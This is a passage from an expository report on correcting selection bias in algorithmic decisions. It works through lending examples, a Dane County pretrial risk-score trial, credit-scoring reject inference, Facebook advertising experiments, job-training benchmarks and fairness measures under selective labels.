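The choice of target may also explain why studies disagree about which income groups would bear the burden of better algorithms. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, methods that found more money audited people with higher incomes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which also used random audits, found that more flexible models shifted audits from high to middle incomes. Those models classified returns as compliant or not, whereas Henderson and colleagues' models predicted an amount.

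Random selection does not correct for errors that examiners miss. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the IRS adjusts its estimates for these errors. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the final figure comes from this statistical adjustment, and the IRS had not analysed why its examiners miss so much.

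### Randomising the advice

A court that would never release defendants at random can still randomly choose the hearings in which the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation. The judge decides every case either way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a trial can show.

Suppose version B's lender buys a risk score and shows it to the officer for a random 1,000 of 2,000 applicants.

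| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 500 | 520 |
| Defaults | 44 | 42 |
| Repaid loans | 456 | 478 |

The officer can make two kinds of mistake. Lending to a future defaulter shows up in the record, but refusing someone who would have repaid does not. Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan. The lottery makes G the same in both groups, apart from chance. Everyone counted in G either got a loan and repaid it or was wrongly refused, so

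mistakes without the score = 44 + (G − 456)

mistakes with the score = 42 + (G − 478)

difference = −2 − 22 = −24

The unknown G cancels when the lender subtracts one total from the other. G is actually 750, so the officer makes 338 mistakes without the score and 314 with it. The lender can't learn either total from the trial, only the difference of 24. Subtracting also helped when the lender compared the officer with the new rule, but an unknown remained because the rule approved people to whom nobody had lent. In the trial, the officer actually made the loans in both groups, so the lender has a record of every outcome the calculation needs.

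The two mistakes need not be equally bad. If wrongly refusing a good applicant costs ℓ times as much as a default, then

change in the cost of mistakes = change in defaults − ℓ × change in repaid loans

D'Amour points out that this requires only figures analysts already compare. Repaid loans are loans minus defaults, so the formula equals (1 + ℓ) times the change in the failure rate, minus ℓ times the change in the approval rate.

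The result does not depend on how the officer reaches a decision, so unrecorded information does not bias it. However, the advice must affect outcomes only through the decision, and advice in one case must not affect decisions in another. A judge who tells a defendant that the algorithm predicts reoffending, for example, might change the defendant's behaviour directly. The trial must also be large. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a difference of 24 mistakes has a standard error of about 26, and the lender would need about 4,600 in each group for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

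### Bounding an algorithm that never decided

The same trial provides less evidence about replacing the officer with an algorithm, because no algorithm decided alone in either group. The lender can easily compute the algorithm's decisions for every past applicant, but can only put bounds on the outcomes in the algorithm's ambiguous set, because those outcomes are missing.

Having two groups tightens those bounds. Suppose a rule approves all 500 strong files and no thin ones, and the strong-file loans in the trial turned out as follows.

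| Strong files | Defaulted | Repaid | Refused | Possible defaults if all 500 got loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 24 | 376 | 100 | 24 to 124 |
| With the score | 22 | 398 | 80 | 22 to 102 |
| Both groups together | at least 24 | at least 398 | | 24 to 102 |

The lottery made the groups alike, so each must contain at least 24 future defaulters and at least 398 future repayers with strong files. The lender uses the larger count of each kind, even though the two counts come from different groups. The number of right decisions the rule makes, minus the number the officer makes without the score, now lies between −116 and +40 instead of −160 and +40. D'Amour notes that these bounds can be tighter than those from the most lenient decision maker alone, the comparison contraction relies on. They are also the tightest available without assumptions about how the two sets of approvals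 overlap, because nobody can observe what the officer would have done with the same applicant in the other group.

### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history, rates the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

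The published analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge disagreed with the tool in 284 of 943 cases when the judge had not seen its recommendation and in 232 of 948 when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation thus raised agreement from 70 to 76 percent. In about seven out of ten disagreements, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

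In the main results, the bad outcome is a new crime. A decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who goes on to commit one, or demands bail from someone who would not have committed one.

| Comparison | Wrongful releases | Needless cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with advice, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Tool alone, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | Substantially more |
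| Language model alone, compared with judge alone | No significant difference | Substantially more |

The advice in the first row could have had a modest benefit or harm that went undetected. A rough calculation from the number of cases gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way for the change in the share of wrong decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the kinds of cases in which showing the recommendation would help, and found them only among people with high scores and a warning for violence. Using advice only in those cases would lower the share of wrong decisions by about 1 percentage point.

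The finding that the tool alone does worse than the judge depends on the weight given to needless bail relative to wrongful release. For all defendants together, the data show the judge doing better only if one needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one wrongful release. At lower ratios, including equal weight, the bounds are too wide to show which does better. The data don't show the tool doing better at any weighting. These results are good evidence that the tool is harsher than the judge, but weaker evidence that it makes more mistakes overall.

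The language model, Llama3, had the same few facts as the scoring tool and had to answer "bail" or "release". It is now an old model, and it lacked whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, so its failure is weak evidence about newer systems with fuller files. Researchers could test newer systems on the same cases without a new randomised experiment, because the method works for any rule whose decisions they can compute afterwards.

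The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases and found that decisions moved moderately toward the tool's recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent were released on a signature when the tool was available and 58 percent when it was not. Yet 28 percent of all defendants in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

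Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool predicted poorly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. But that comparison leaves out people who stayed in jail until their case ended. If judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, those they released would look safer than high scorers in general, and the tool would seem less accurate than it was.

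The other explanation is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave after release on a signature but not after a demand for bail. If so, moving 13 in every 100 people from a signature to bail would prevent less than one case of misconduct on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that counting right and wrong decisions is limited for this reason. Their measure counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime after release on a signature, even if that person would also commit it after paying bail.

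### Recommendations without a lottery

The judges in Dane County received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Kentucky's 2011 bail reform helps estimate the effect of a recommendation alone, because judges there already saw risk scores. The reform added only a recommendation against money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which received no recommendation against money bail before or after the reform. A second comparison used only cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

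With this recommendation, decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half. Judges already had the risk scores, so the recommendation did not work only by informing them about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that designed it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Judges who served more Black defendants followed it less, which helps explain the racial gap at equal risk scores described earlier.

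This was not a randomised trial, and its estimate assumes that the two kinds of cases would have changed in parallel without the reform. They had done so before it, which supports that assumption. The effect is larger than most others in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on courts and concluded that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason if they did not follow the recommendation, which may be why so many followed it.

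Liu and colleagues summarise two examples from education that show how much may depend on what follows a prediction. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide student advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The Georgia State trial tested the whole programme, so it does not show what the predictions would have achieved without the advisers. The Wisconsin finding is less certain because the warnings were not assigned at random. Neither study measured how training data free of selection bias would have changed the results.

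### From the trial to everyday use

The Dane County trial tested one tool in one county. A tool that has little effect where judges already release most people might have a larger effect where they jail most of them. The research group behind the trial is running similar trials elsewhere, which should show whether the result is typical.

Spillovers are harder to rule out. The same judge decided cases with and without the tool, and a judge who has read hundreds of risk scores may start to assess risk the way the tool does, even in cases without a score. Decisions in the two groups would become more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make spillovers less likely. This prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's earlier score, but the judge can still learn from other defendants' scores. Assigning the tool to whole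 courthouses instead of single hearings would help, but it would require many courthouses.

Trials are also slow. Dane County assigned cases at random from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, followed the defendants for two years and received the final report in January 2024. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), had already announced that from 3 January 2020 the court would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

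By then the conditions of the trial no longer applied. Judges who see a score at every hearing may start to rely on it, or stop reading it. The people being judged can also change their behaviour, which is why the IRS keeps the details of its audit selection secret. A lender that starts approving a new kind of applicant may attract more of them, and the newcomers may differ from the 50 it approved by lottery. Those 50 loans are evidence about one year's applicants under one year's policy, so the lender would have to keep making some loans at random to keep its estimate up to date.

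## How accurate are the corrections when the true answer is known?

In version B, the lender now has two estimates of the share of applicants who would default. Reweighting the officer's record gave 13 percent, while lending to 50 refused applicants chosen by lottery gave about 25 percent, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The estimates are more than three standard errors apart, so the lender can conclude that reweighting failed. In version A, both methods would give about 25 percent.

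Researchers test a correction by applying it to selected data and comparing the estimate with the result of an experiment or with a sample in which the institution approved everyone. Such comparisons are rare because few institutions will pay for random approvals, but they exist in lending, advertising and job training.

### Loans approved at random

Monedo, an online lender, made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. It approved 1,967 random applicants without scoring them, so this group includes people it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* treats their repayments as the true answer and uses them to test models built on 39,579 ordinary loans and 18,047 refused applications, with 2,409 facts about each applicant. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the ordinary loans, 39 percent went bad, compared with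 66 percent of the loans to random applicants.

These rates aren't quite consistent with the number of applications. Approved applicants make up 69 percent of the scored applications, so even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58 percent. The paper gives Monedo's historical approval rate as 20 to 40 percent, so the data may leave out many refusals. The random loans may also come from a different period, in which case some of the gap between the two groups is not due to selection.

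The researchers first tested how well a lender could predict a model's performance before using it. They estimated it in several ways without the random loans, then checked the estimates against those loans. The measures included the AUC and the bad rate, which is the share of loans that would go bad if the lender approved the 20 to 40 percent of applicants the model ranks safest. The true values were about 0.80 for the AUC and 24 percent for the bad rate.

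| How the lender tests the model | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| On approved borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| On reweighted borrowers | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimate | Not available | 11.7 points |
| With simulated outcomes for refused applicants | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The paper describes the uncorrected estimates as too optimistic, so a lender relying on them would have more bad loans than it expected.

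The method in the last row, which the researchers call Bayesian evaluation, uses an existing scorecard to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default. It randomly draws an outcome for each of them with that probability, measures the model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and repeats these steps until the average performance settles. This is a form of outcome modelling, so it would work in version A but not in version B. It probably worked at Monedo because software made the lending decisions from stored facts, so unrecorded information could have had little influence on them.

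Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that some applicants of every kind were accepted, but Monedo's scorecard had excluded some kinds altogether. The doubly robust result is weak evidence against that method in general, because the researchers had to adapt it and their version predicted outcomes poorly from so many variables.

Testing on approved borrowers can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained one type of model with many settings. They compared each version's AUC among approved borrowers with its AUC in a sample that included people the lender would normally refuse. The rank correlation between the two was 0.01, so choosing the version that did best on approved borrowers was hardly better than choosing at random. But the versions may have been similar in quality,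 which would weaken the correlation even without selection.

### Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders have long tried to improve their training data through *reject inference*: guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and training the model on those guesses too. *Fighting Sampling Bias* compares several versions of this method with other corrections by testing them on the random loans.

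| How the lender trains the model | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count every refused applicant as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's two steps, with a flexible outcome model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands of predicted risk and randomly labels a share of each band as bad. Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, first excludes the refused applicants who least resemble past borrowers. It then uses a simple model to label only the remaining applicants it can classify most confidently, and trains a stronger model on the enlarged data. In the researchers' simulations, labelling about 9 percent of refused applicants gave better results on most measures than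 labelling all of them, because wrong labels add errors to the training data.

The bivariate probit, a variant of Heckman's model, did much worse than no correction. The researchers blame its simple equations, which work poorly with thousands of noisy variables, and the close link between Monedo's approvals and the risk of default. The two-step version did better when it used a flexible model of the outcome, but it hardly changed the bad rate. Only self-learning lowered that rate by more than half a point. The paper's significance tests count 100 overlapping resamples of the same data as independent trials, so they probably overstate how certain the ranking is.

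Better testing increased profit more than better training did. The researchers calculated profits for hypothetical loans averaging $375, assuming the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Self-learning, the training method, added $2.97 per loan. Bayesian evaluation, the testing method, added $29.27 when the lender used it to decide what share of applicants to approve. The $29.27 figure looks too high, because the paper also reports a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Even $21 is several times the gain from self-learning.

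The likely reason is that training and testing support different decisions. A model trained only on approved borrowers already ranked Monedo's applicants almost as well as the corrected models did. A lender that has already decided how many loans to make needs only that ranking. To decide how many to make, the lender also needs to know how many will go bad, and a test on approved borrowers gets that number wrong.

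Banasik, Crook and Thomas made a similar comparison in 2003, using a lender's confidential data that included the outcomes of applicants it would normally refuse. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias*, they also found that a model's measured accuracy differed between accepted applicants and a representative sample. Crook and Banasik later found that reweighting helped less when a lender accepted more of its applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues cite several studies, including some by Banasik and Crook, that found little evidence that traditional reject inference improves a model. Monedo's results fit this pattern, even though its data are far richer.

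### Adverts on Facebook

Facebook's software decides who sees an advert, and it favours people who are likely to respond. Those people might have bought the product anyway. As in the child-welfare example, everyone has a recorded outcome, but nobody can observe what the people who saw the advert would have done without it.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment included about 7.4 million people. Facebook had randomly assigned people to a control group, who could not see the advert, or a test group, who might see it. Comparing the two groups gave the true effect, apart from sampling error.

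The researchers then set the control group aside, as if there had been no experiment. Within the test group, they compared people who had seen the advert with those who had not, and adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded facts. These included age, recent activity on Facebook, past purchases and the platform's prediction of how each person would respond. They tried double machine learning and a matching method that compares people with similar estimated chances of seeing the advert.

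The table gives the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which the advert increased an outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose 1,240 people who saw an advert bought the product. The advert caused 240 of those purchases if the lift was 24 percent, but only 59 if it was 5 percent.

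Double machine learning was clearly better than matching, but its estimates still differed significantly from the experiment's in 75 percent of the cases where the experiment had found an effect. Both methods were more accurate in larger experiments and when fewer people in the test group had seen the advert, since this left more people for comparison. All the experiments had at least a million people in the test group, so estimates for smaller campaigns may well be worse.

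Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time someone opens a page, advertisers compete in an automated auction, and the result depends on details that Facebook doesn't usually store. Lack of overlap is a less likely explanation, because chance also affects who sees an advert. Two similar people may see different adverts if one scrolls further or if an advertiser has already spent that day's budget.

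### A job-training programme

The economist Robert LaLonde ran the best-known test of this kind, using a 1970s experiment called the National Supported Work programme. The programme offered training and work experience to people with very poor job prospects and chose participants by lottery. Among the men in LaLonde's data, it raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

LaLonde (1986) replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys and tried to recover this figure with the statistical methods of the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which would mean the training had reduced earnings. The men in the surveys were very different from those in the experiment, who had earned an average of about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. Heckman's two-step method came somewhat closer to the true effect, but its results varied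 widely with the choice of excluded variables.

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba got more hopeful results for a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. The experimental effect for this subset was $1,794, and their estimates came close to that when they compared participants only with similar men from the surveys.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the analysis with ten estimators, including modern machine-learning methods. Several came close to $1,794 with data from the Current Population Survey, but the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics.

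They then improved overlap by dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the estimates much closer to one another. In the first survey, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the experimental effect for the remaining men. In the second, every estimate was negative, although the experimental effect was $306. The samples had become so small that these differences could be due to chance.

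Imbens and Xu doubt that even the successful estimates were right for the right reason. They ran a *placebo test*, which estimates an effect that must be zero. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed what people earned in 1975. But after adjustment for the other recorded facts, every method produced a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings. The participants therefore differed from the survey members in ways those facts did not capture. Earnings in 1975 may account for the difference, in which case the main analysis corrects for it. Alternatively, something unrecorded may have lowered the participants' earnings both before and after the programme.

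Version B's lender could run a similar test using the missed phone bills, if they were due before people applied for the loan. Among thin-file applicants, 28 of the 100 whom the officer approved had missed bills (28 percent), compared with 152 of the 400 refused (38 percent). The officer's decision can't have affected earlier bills, and the gap is about twice its standard error, so it suggests that the officer picked better risks among applicants with the same type of file. Even without a gap, the officer might have picked better risks by noticing something unrelated to phone bills.

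A method can estimate the average effect accurately and still make large errors for individuals. In the full data from the first survey, one modern method estimated the average effect well, but its estimates for different kinds of participants ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. The experimental data gave a range from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. An institution that used the survey-based estimates to choose whom to train could therefore make poor choices.

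### Missing information, poor overlap or model error

These failures don't all have the same cause. In the job-training data, poor overlap explains much of the disagreement between methods, because dropping people without counterparts brought the estimates together. It doesn't explain why the estimates could still be wrong when they agreed. At Facebook, better modelling removed a large part of the error, but it still made the median effect on purchases look almost five times as large as it was. Missing information is the most convincing explanation for the remaining error.

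At Monedo, missing information was probably a smaller problem than the lack of overlap between accepted and refused applicants and the difficulty of fitting models to thousands of facts. This may be why simulating the refused applicants' outcomes worked so well there. The same method could fail badly at a bank whose officers interview applicants, because they may learn things that the data doesn't record.

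Outcome modelling, matching and double machine learning all assume that selection depended only on recorded information. Unrecorded information can bias all of them in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. It is more useful to know how the institution made its decisions, or to run a placebo test with an outcome closely related to the one of interest. For example, researchers studying lottery winners had six years of earnings from before the win, and Imbens and Xu found that the placebo tests strongly supported the assumption about selection.

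### Why simulated selection is a weaker test

Most studies don't have random approvals to use as a benchmark, so they start with complete data, hide some of the outcomes according to a rule, and test whether a correction can recover them. This shows whether the correction works under that rule, but not whether loan officers or judges follow a similar one.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* tests the doubly robust method in simulations and on real loans, with conflicting results. In the simulations, the method estimated the bad rate more accurately than a test on approved borrowers alone. On Monedo's real loans, its error was more than three times that of the uncorrected test.

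The choice of rule can also determine which method performs better. In the same study, a simulated lender sometimes overrode its scorecard because of a fact missing from the record. Self-learning did better than Heckman's model when overrides were rare, but worse when they affected more than about a fifth of applications. To set a realistic override rate, a researcher would have to know how often real lenders use information they don't record.

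Some credit researchers use only approved borrowers and treat the riskiest as if the lender had refused them. The outcomes are real, but the data still exclude the applicants whom the lender actually refused. If loan officers refused those applicants for unrecorded reasons, setting aside the riskiest approved borrowers won't reproduce that selection.

Simulations are still useful for finding when a method fails. If a correction can't recover the true answer when all its assumptions hold, we have little reason to trust it with real data.

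### When a biased estimate leads to the right decision

A lender deciding whether to approve a group of applicants only needs to know whether their default rate is below the highest one it can accept, not the exact rate. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) argue in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* that biased data can therefore support good decisions, sometimes better ones than a small experiment would.

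In Version B's record, the default rates are 6 percent for strong files and 20 percent for thin ones, while the true rates are 10 and 40 percent. If the lender accepts any group with a rate below 15 percent, it correctly approves strong files and refuses thin ones. If its limit is 30 percent, it wrongly approves thin files. The bias changes a decision only when the limit lies between the estimated rate and the true one.

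A larger data set can make up for some bias because its estimates vary less by chance. Let m be the distance between the true effect and the threshold, and b the amount by which bias moves the estimate towards the threshold. Let s₁ be the standard error of the estimate from the large, biased data set and s₂ that of an unbiased estimate from a small experiment. If both estimates are normally distributed, the biased one is more likely to be on the correct side when

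(m − b) / s₁ > m / s₂

or equivalently b / m < 1 − s₁ / s₂.

Suppose the true effect is 4 points above the threshold, and the experiment's standard error is also 4 points. The experiment then leads to the right decision 84 percent of the time. An estimate with a downward bias of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point leads to the right decision 98 percent of the time. If the downward bias is 5 points, that falls to 16 percent, and collecting more data of the same kind makes the wrong decision even more likely. An upward bias would make the right decision more likely.

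Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on 7,700 simulated data sets, to which they added different amounts of bias. Models trained on biased data often did at least as well as models trained on small experiments, especially when the bias exaggerated the average effect. But when the bias cancelled out the average effect and the biased and experimental data sets were the same size, the models trained on biased data did as well in only 1.2 percent of cases.

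They also used a real advertising experiment with nearly 14 million people, in which the advert raised the share who visited a website by 1.03 percentage points. To create selection, they removed some people who had seen the advert but were unlikely to visit, and some who had not seen it but were likely to. They then deleted the information they had used to choose these people. Simply comparing those who had seen the advert with those who had not now gave an effect of 4.08 points. Even so, a model trained on 6.3 million of these biased cases was generally better at choosing whom to show the advert than a model trained on 50,000 experimental cases. The experimental model was better only when the advertiser could target a small share of people. Because the selection was again simulated, the test shows that this result is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice.

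Their argument doesn't help when the threshold lies between the estimate and the truth, as it does when version B's lender compares the new rule with the officer. In the record, the rule's default rate is lower than the officer's, but its true rate is higher. Facebook's advertisers could make the same mistake. If a campaign had to raise purchases by 10 percent to pay for itself, the median experimental result, 5 percent, would be too low, while the median from double machine learning, 24 percent, would be high enough.

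Biased estimates are also a poor basis for decisions that depend on an amount, such as how much money to set aside for defaults. They can rank people in the wrong order if the bias is larger for some than for others, as may have happened with the heart models trained on selectively tested patients. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest checks for signs that bias has changed the ranking, but a model that passes them may still rank people wrongly. A model that makes better decisions on average can still make worse ones for a particular group.

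The lender's records don't show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold, but bounds on the rate may. If the gap between refused and approved applicants is 0 to 30 percentage points, as assumed earlier, the rate for strong files is between 6 and 12 percent. That whole range is below a threshold of 15 percent, so the lender can approve the group without knowing the exact rate.

An experiment that is too small to train a good model can also help to choose between models. In the advertising study, the 50,000 experimental cases were enough to show that the model trained on biased data usually made better choices than the one trained on those cases.

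## Can unequal treatment of groups be measured from selected data?

A lender may also want to know whether its rule treats two groups of applicants equally. Past decisions distort that comparison if they left outcomes unobserved more often in one group than in the other.

Suppose version A's lender approves applicants with strong files and refuses those with thin ones. It wants to compare the share of good applicants (those who would repay) that this rule refuses among older and younger people. In both age groups, 10 percent of people with strong files and 40 percent of those with thin files would default. The table shows 1,000 older applicants and two possible groups of 1,000 younger ones.

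| | Strong files (past loans) | Thin files (past loans) | Good applicants refused, according to the record | Good applicants refused, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 (400) | 500 (100) | 60 of 420 (14%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Younger, same mix of files | 500 (400) | 500 (25) | 15 of 375 (4%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Younger, more thin files | 250 (200) | 750 (50) | 30 of 210 (14%) | 450 of 675 (67%) |

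If younger and older applicants have the same share of thin files, the rule treats the groups alike. But the officer lent to only 25 younger people with thin files, so the record contains few of the good younger applicants whom the rule would refuse, and the rule seems to favour the young. If thin files are more common among younger applicants, the rule refuses a far larger share of good applicants who are young than of those who are older, yet the share in the record is 14 percent for both groups.

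Comparing approval rates avoids this problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies repeated decisions, notes that this comparison needs no outcomes. In the last row, the rule approves 25 percent of younger applicants and 50 percent of older ones. But approval rates alone don't show whether equally good applicants have equal chances of approval.

### Equal on the record, unequal among applicants

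A common remedy for unequal error rates is to give each group its own cut-off. In a method Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, the lender sets the cut-offs so that good applicants have the same chance of approval in every group, a standard called *equal opportunity*. Among past borrowers, the older group and the younger group, which has more thin files, already meet this standard, so a lender that checked only past borrowers would change nothing.

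Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, worked out how much inequality remains. For each group, take the true share of good applicants refused and subtract the recorded share. If the recorded shares are equal, the remaining gap is the difference between the two results:

(66.7 − 14.3) − (40 − 14.3) = 26.7 percentage points

Borrowers usually have better scores than applicants in general, because lenders prefer strong applications. Kallus and Zhou proved that equalising the approval rates of good borrowers across two groups leaves one group at a disadvantage among applicants if past selection raised its good borrowers' scores more than the other group's, throughout the range where the cut-offs lie. They describe such a group as having received less benefit of the doubt. In their simulated loan example, this happened when the lender equalised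 the rates at any level from 58 to 95 percent.

They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the population of each police precinct. The model still targeted 11 percent of innocent white people, but 14 to 15 percent of innocent Black people and 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people.

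These percentages are rough. The model's inputs included the officers' reasons for suspicion, and the reweighting assumed that these reasons were as common among all residents of a given race in a precinct as among those stopped. That is hard to believe, since officers presumably stopped people because they looked suspicious.

Kallus and Zhou also propose reweighting as the remedy. In the last row of the loan table, each younger borrower with a thin file represents 15 applicants and each one with a strong file represents 1.25. The weighted record gives the correct 67 percent. This works only if selection depended on recorded information. Otherwise the lender has to use bounds, as in the comparison of income groups at the Australian bank.

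### How bias against a group can make a model favour it

Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice when the decision makers used unrecorded information. Many people expect such a model to repeat the prejudice.

Suppose the lender now has one officer who interviews everyone but demands more of younger applicants. This officer holds older applicants with thin files to the standards of the lenient officer from the lottery, and younger ones to those of the strict officer. Each age group has 500 applicants with thin files, 60 percent of whom would repay.

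| What the model learns to predict for thin files | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among borrowers | 65% | 80% |
| The officer's approval, among all applicants | 84% | 20% |
| A loan that was granted and repaid, among all applicants | 55% | 16% |
| True share who would repay | 60% | 60% |

The first model favors younger applicants because the loan officer approved only the younger applicants who did very well in the interview. If the officer had treated them as leniently as older applicants, the model would have predicted 65 percent for both groups.

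The argument needs little mathematics. Let r(x) be the share of applicants with file x who would repay, and let u be what the interview adds to or subtracts from a person's chance. The officer approves older applicants if r(x) + u is at least c, and younger ones if it is at least c + b, where b measures the bias. A model trained on borrowers learns

r(x) + average of u among those approved

A larger b removes the younger applicants with the lowest u, so the average for the rest rises or stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. The predictions for younger applicants become more favourable and less accurate. If a lender relied on these predictions, 40 percent of its new thin-file borrowers would default instead of the predicted 20.

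This result requires that outcomes are known only for approved applicants and that the officer uses information the model lacks. The officer must also judge both groups equally well and treat them differently only by setting a higher bar for one, though the result still holds if the officer makes some random errors in judgement. An officer who believes false stereotypes about the young, or learns less from interviewing them, may produce a different pattern.

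The model must also predict the actual outcome. If it predicts the officer's approval, or counts every refused applicant as a failure, it reproduces the bias, as the second and third rows show. Finally, each applicant's group must be an input to the model or be possible to infer from the file. If neither is true, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth also used data on more than 350,000 stop-and-frisk searches. They treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as unrecorded and hid some search results to simulate different degrees of bias. In policing, bias means searching more people in a group on weaker grounds, so the searches find contraband less often. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, a model trained on search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half. Models that predicted searches, or counted everyone unsearched as carrying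 nothing, placed more of them in that half. The simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often reversal happens in practice, because the bias was artificial.

This result is compatible with Kallus and Zhou's. Their main interpretation starts from correct risk scores and concerns the cut-offs a lender derives from them. In Rambachan and Roth's model, the scores are wrong and nobody adjusts them for fairness. A lender with a harsh officer could have both problems, so it can't infer from the officer's bias alone which group its model will favour.

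### When the intervention changed the outcome

In child welfare or education, everyone has a recorded outcome, but an intervention may have changed it. Coston and colleagues show how this can distort measures of fairness, using the example of a school that offers tutoring. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail an exam without help, and a model flags exactly those 80 students. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and 20 of the boys who would have failed now pass. According to the recorded results, the model wrongly flagged 20 of the 80 boys who passed and none of the 60 girls who passed. The model therefore appears unfair to boys, although it correctly identified who needed help.

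Coston and colleagues proved when equality on recorded outcomes implies equality on potential outcomes. For the simplest measure, how common the bad outcome is in each group, the reasoning starts from an identity:

recorded rate = rate without the intervention − share of the group whom the intervention saved

The last term is net of any cases the intervention caused. So if the recorded rates are equal, the rates without the intervention are equal exactly when the intervention saved the same share of each group. This is unlikely if one group gets help more often at the same level of risk, or if the help works better for one group. For the accuracy of the model's positive and negative predictions, the same condition applies separately to people the model flags and people it doesn't. A longer condition applies to *equalised odds*, which requires equal error rates among people who have the bad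 outcome and among those who don't. The theorems hold even if unrecorded information influenced who got help.

Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk. The intervention cut the chance of a bad outcome by 90 percent, but 71 percent of one group received it and only 40 percent of the other. To test a standard fix, the researchers adjusted a model's scores to equalise odds on recorded outcomes. The table shows how far the model's average predicted risk fell below 1 among people who had the bad outcome, so higher numbers mean that it underestimated their risk more.

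| | Group helped more often | Group helped less often |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before the fix | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after the fix | 0.63 | 0.63 |
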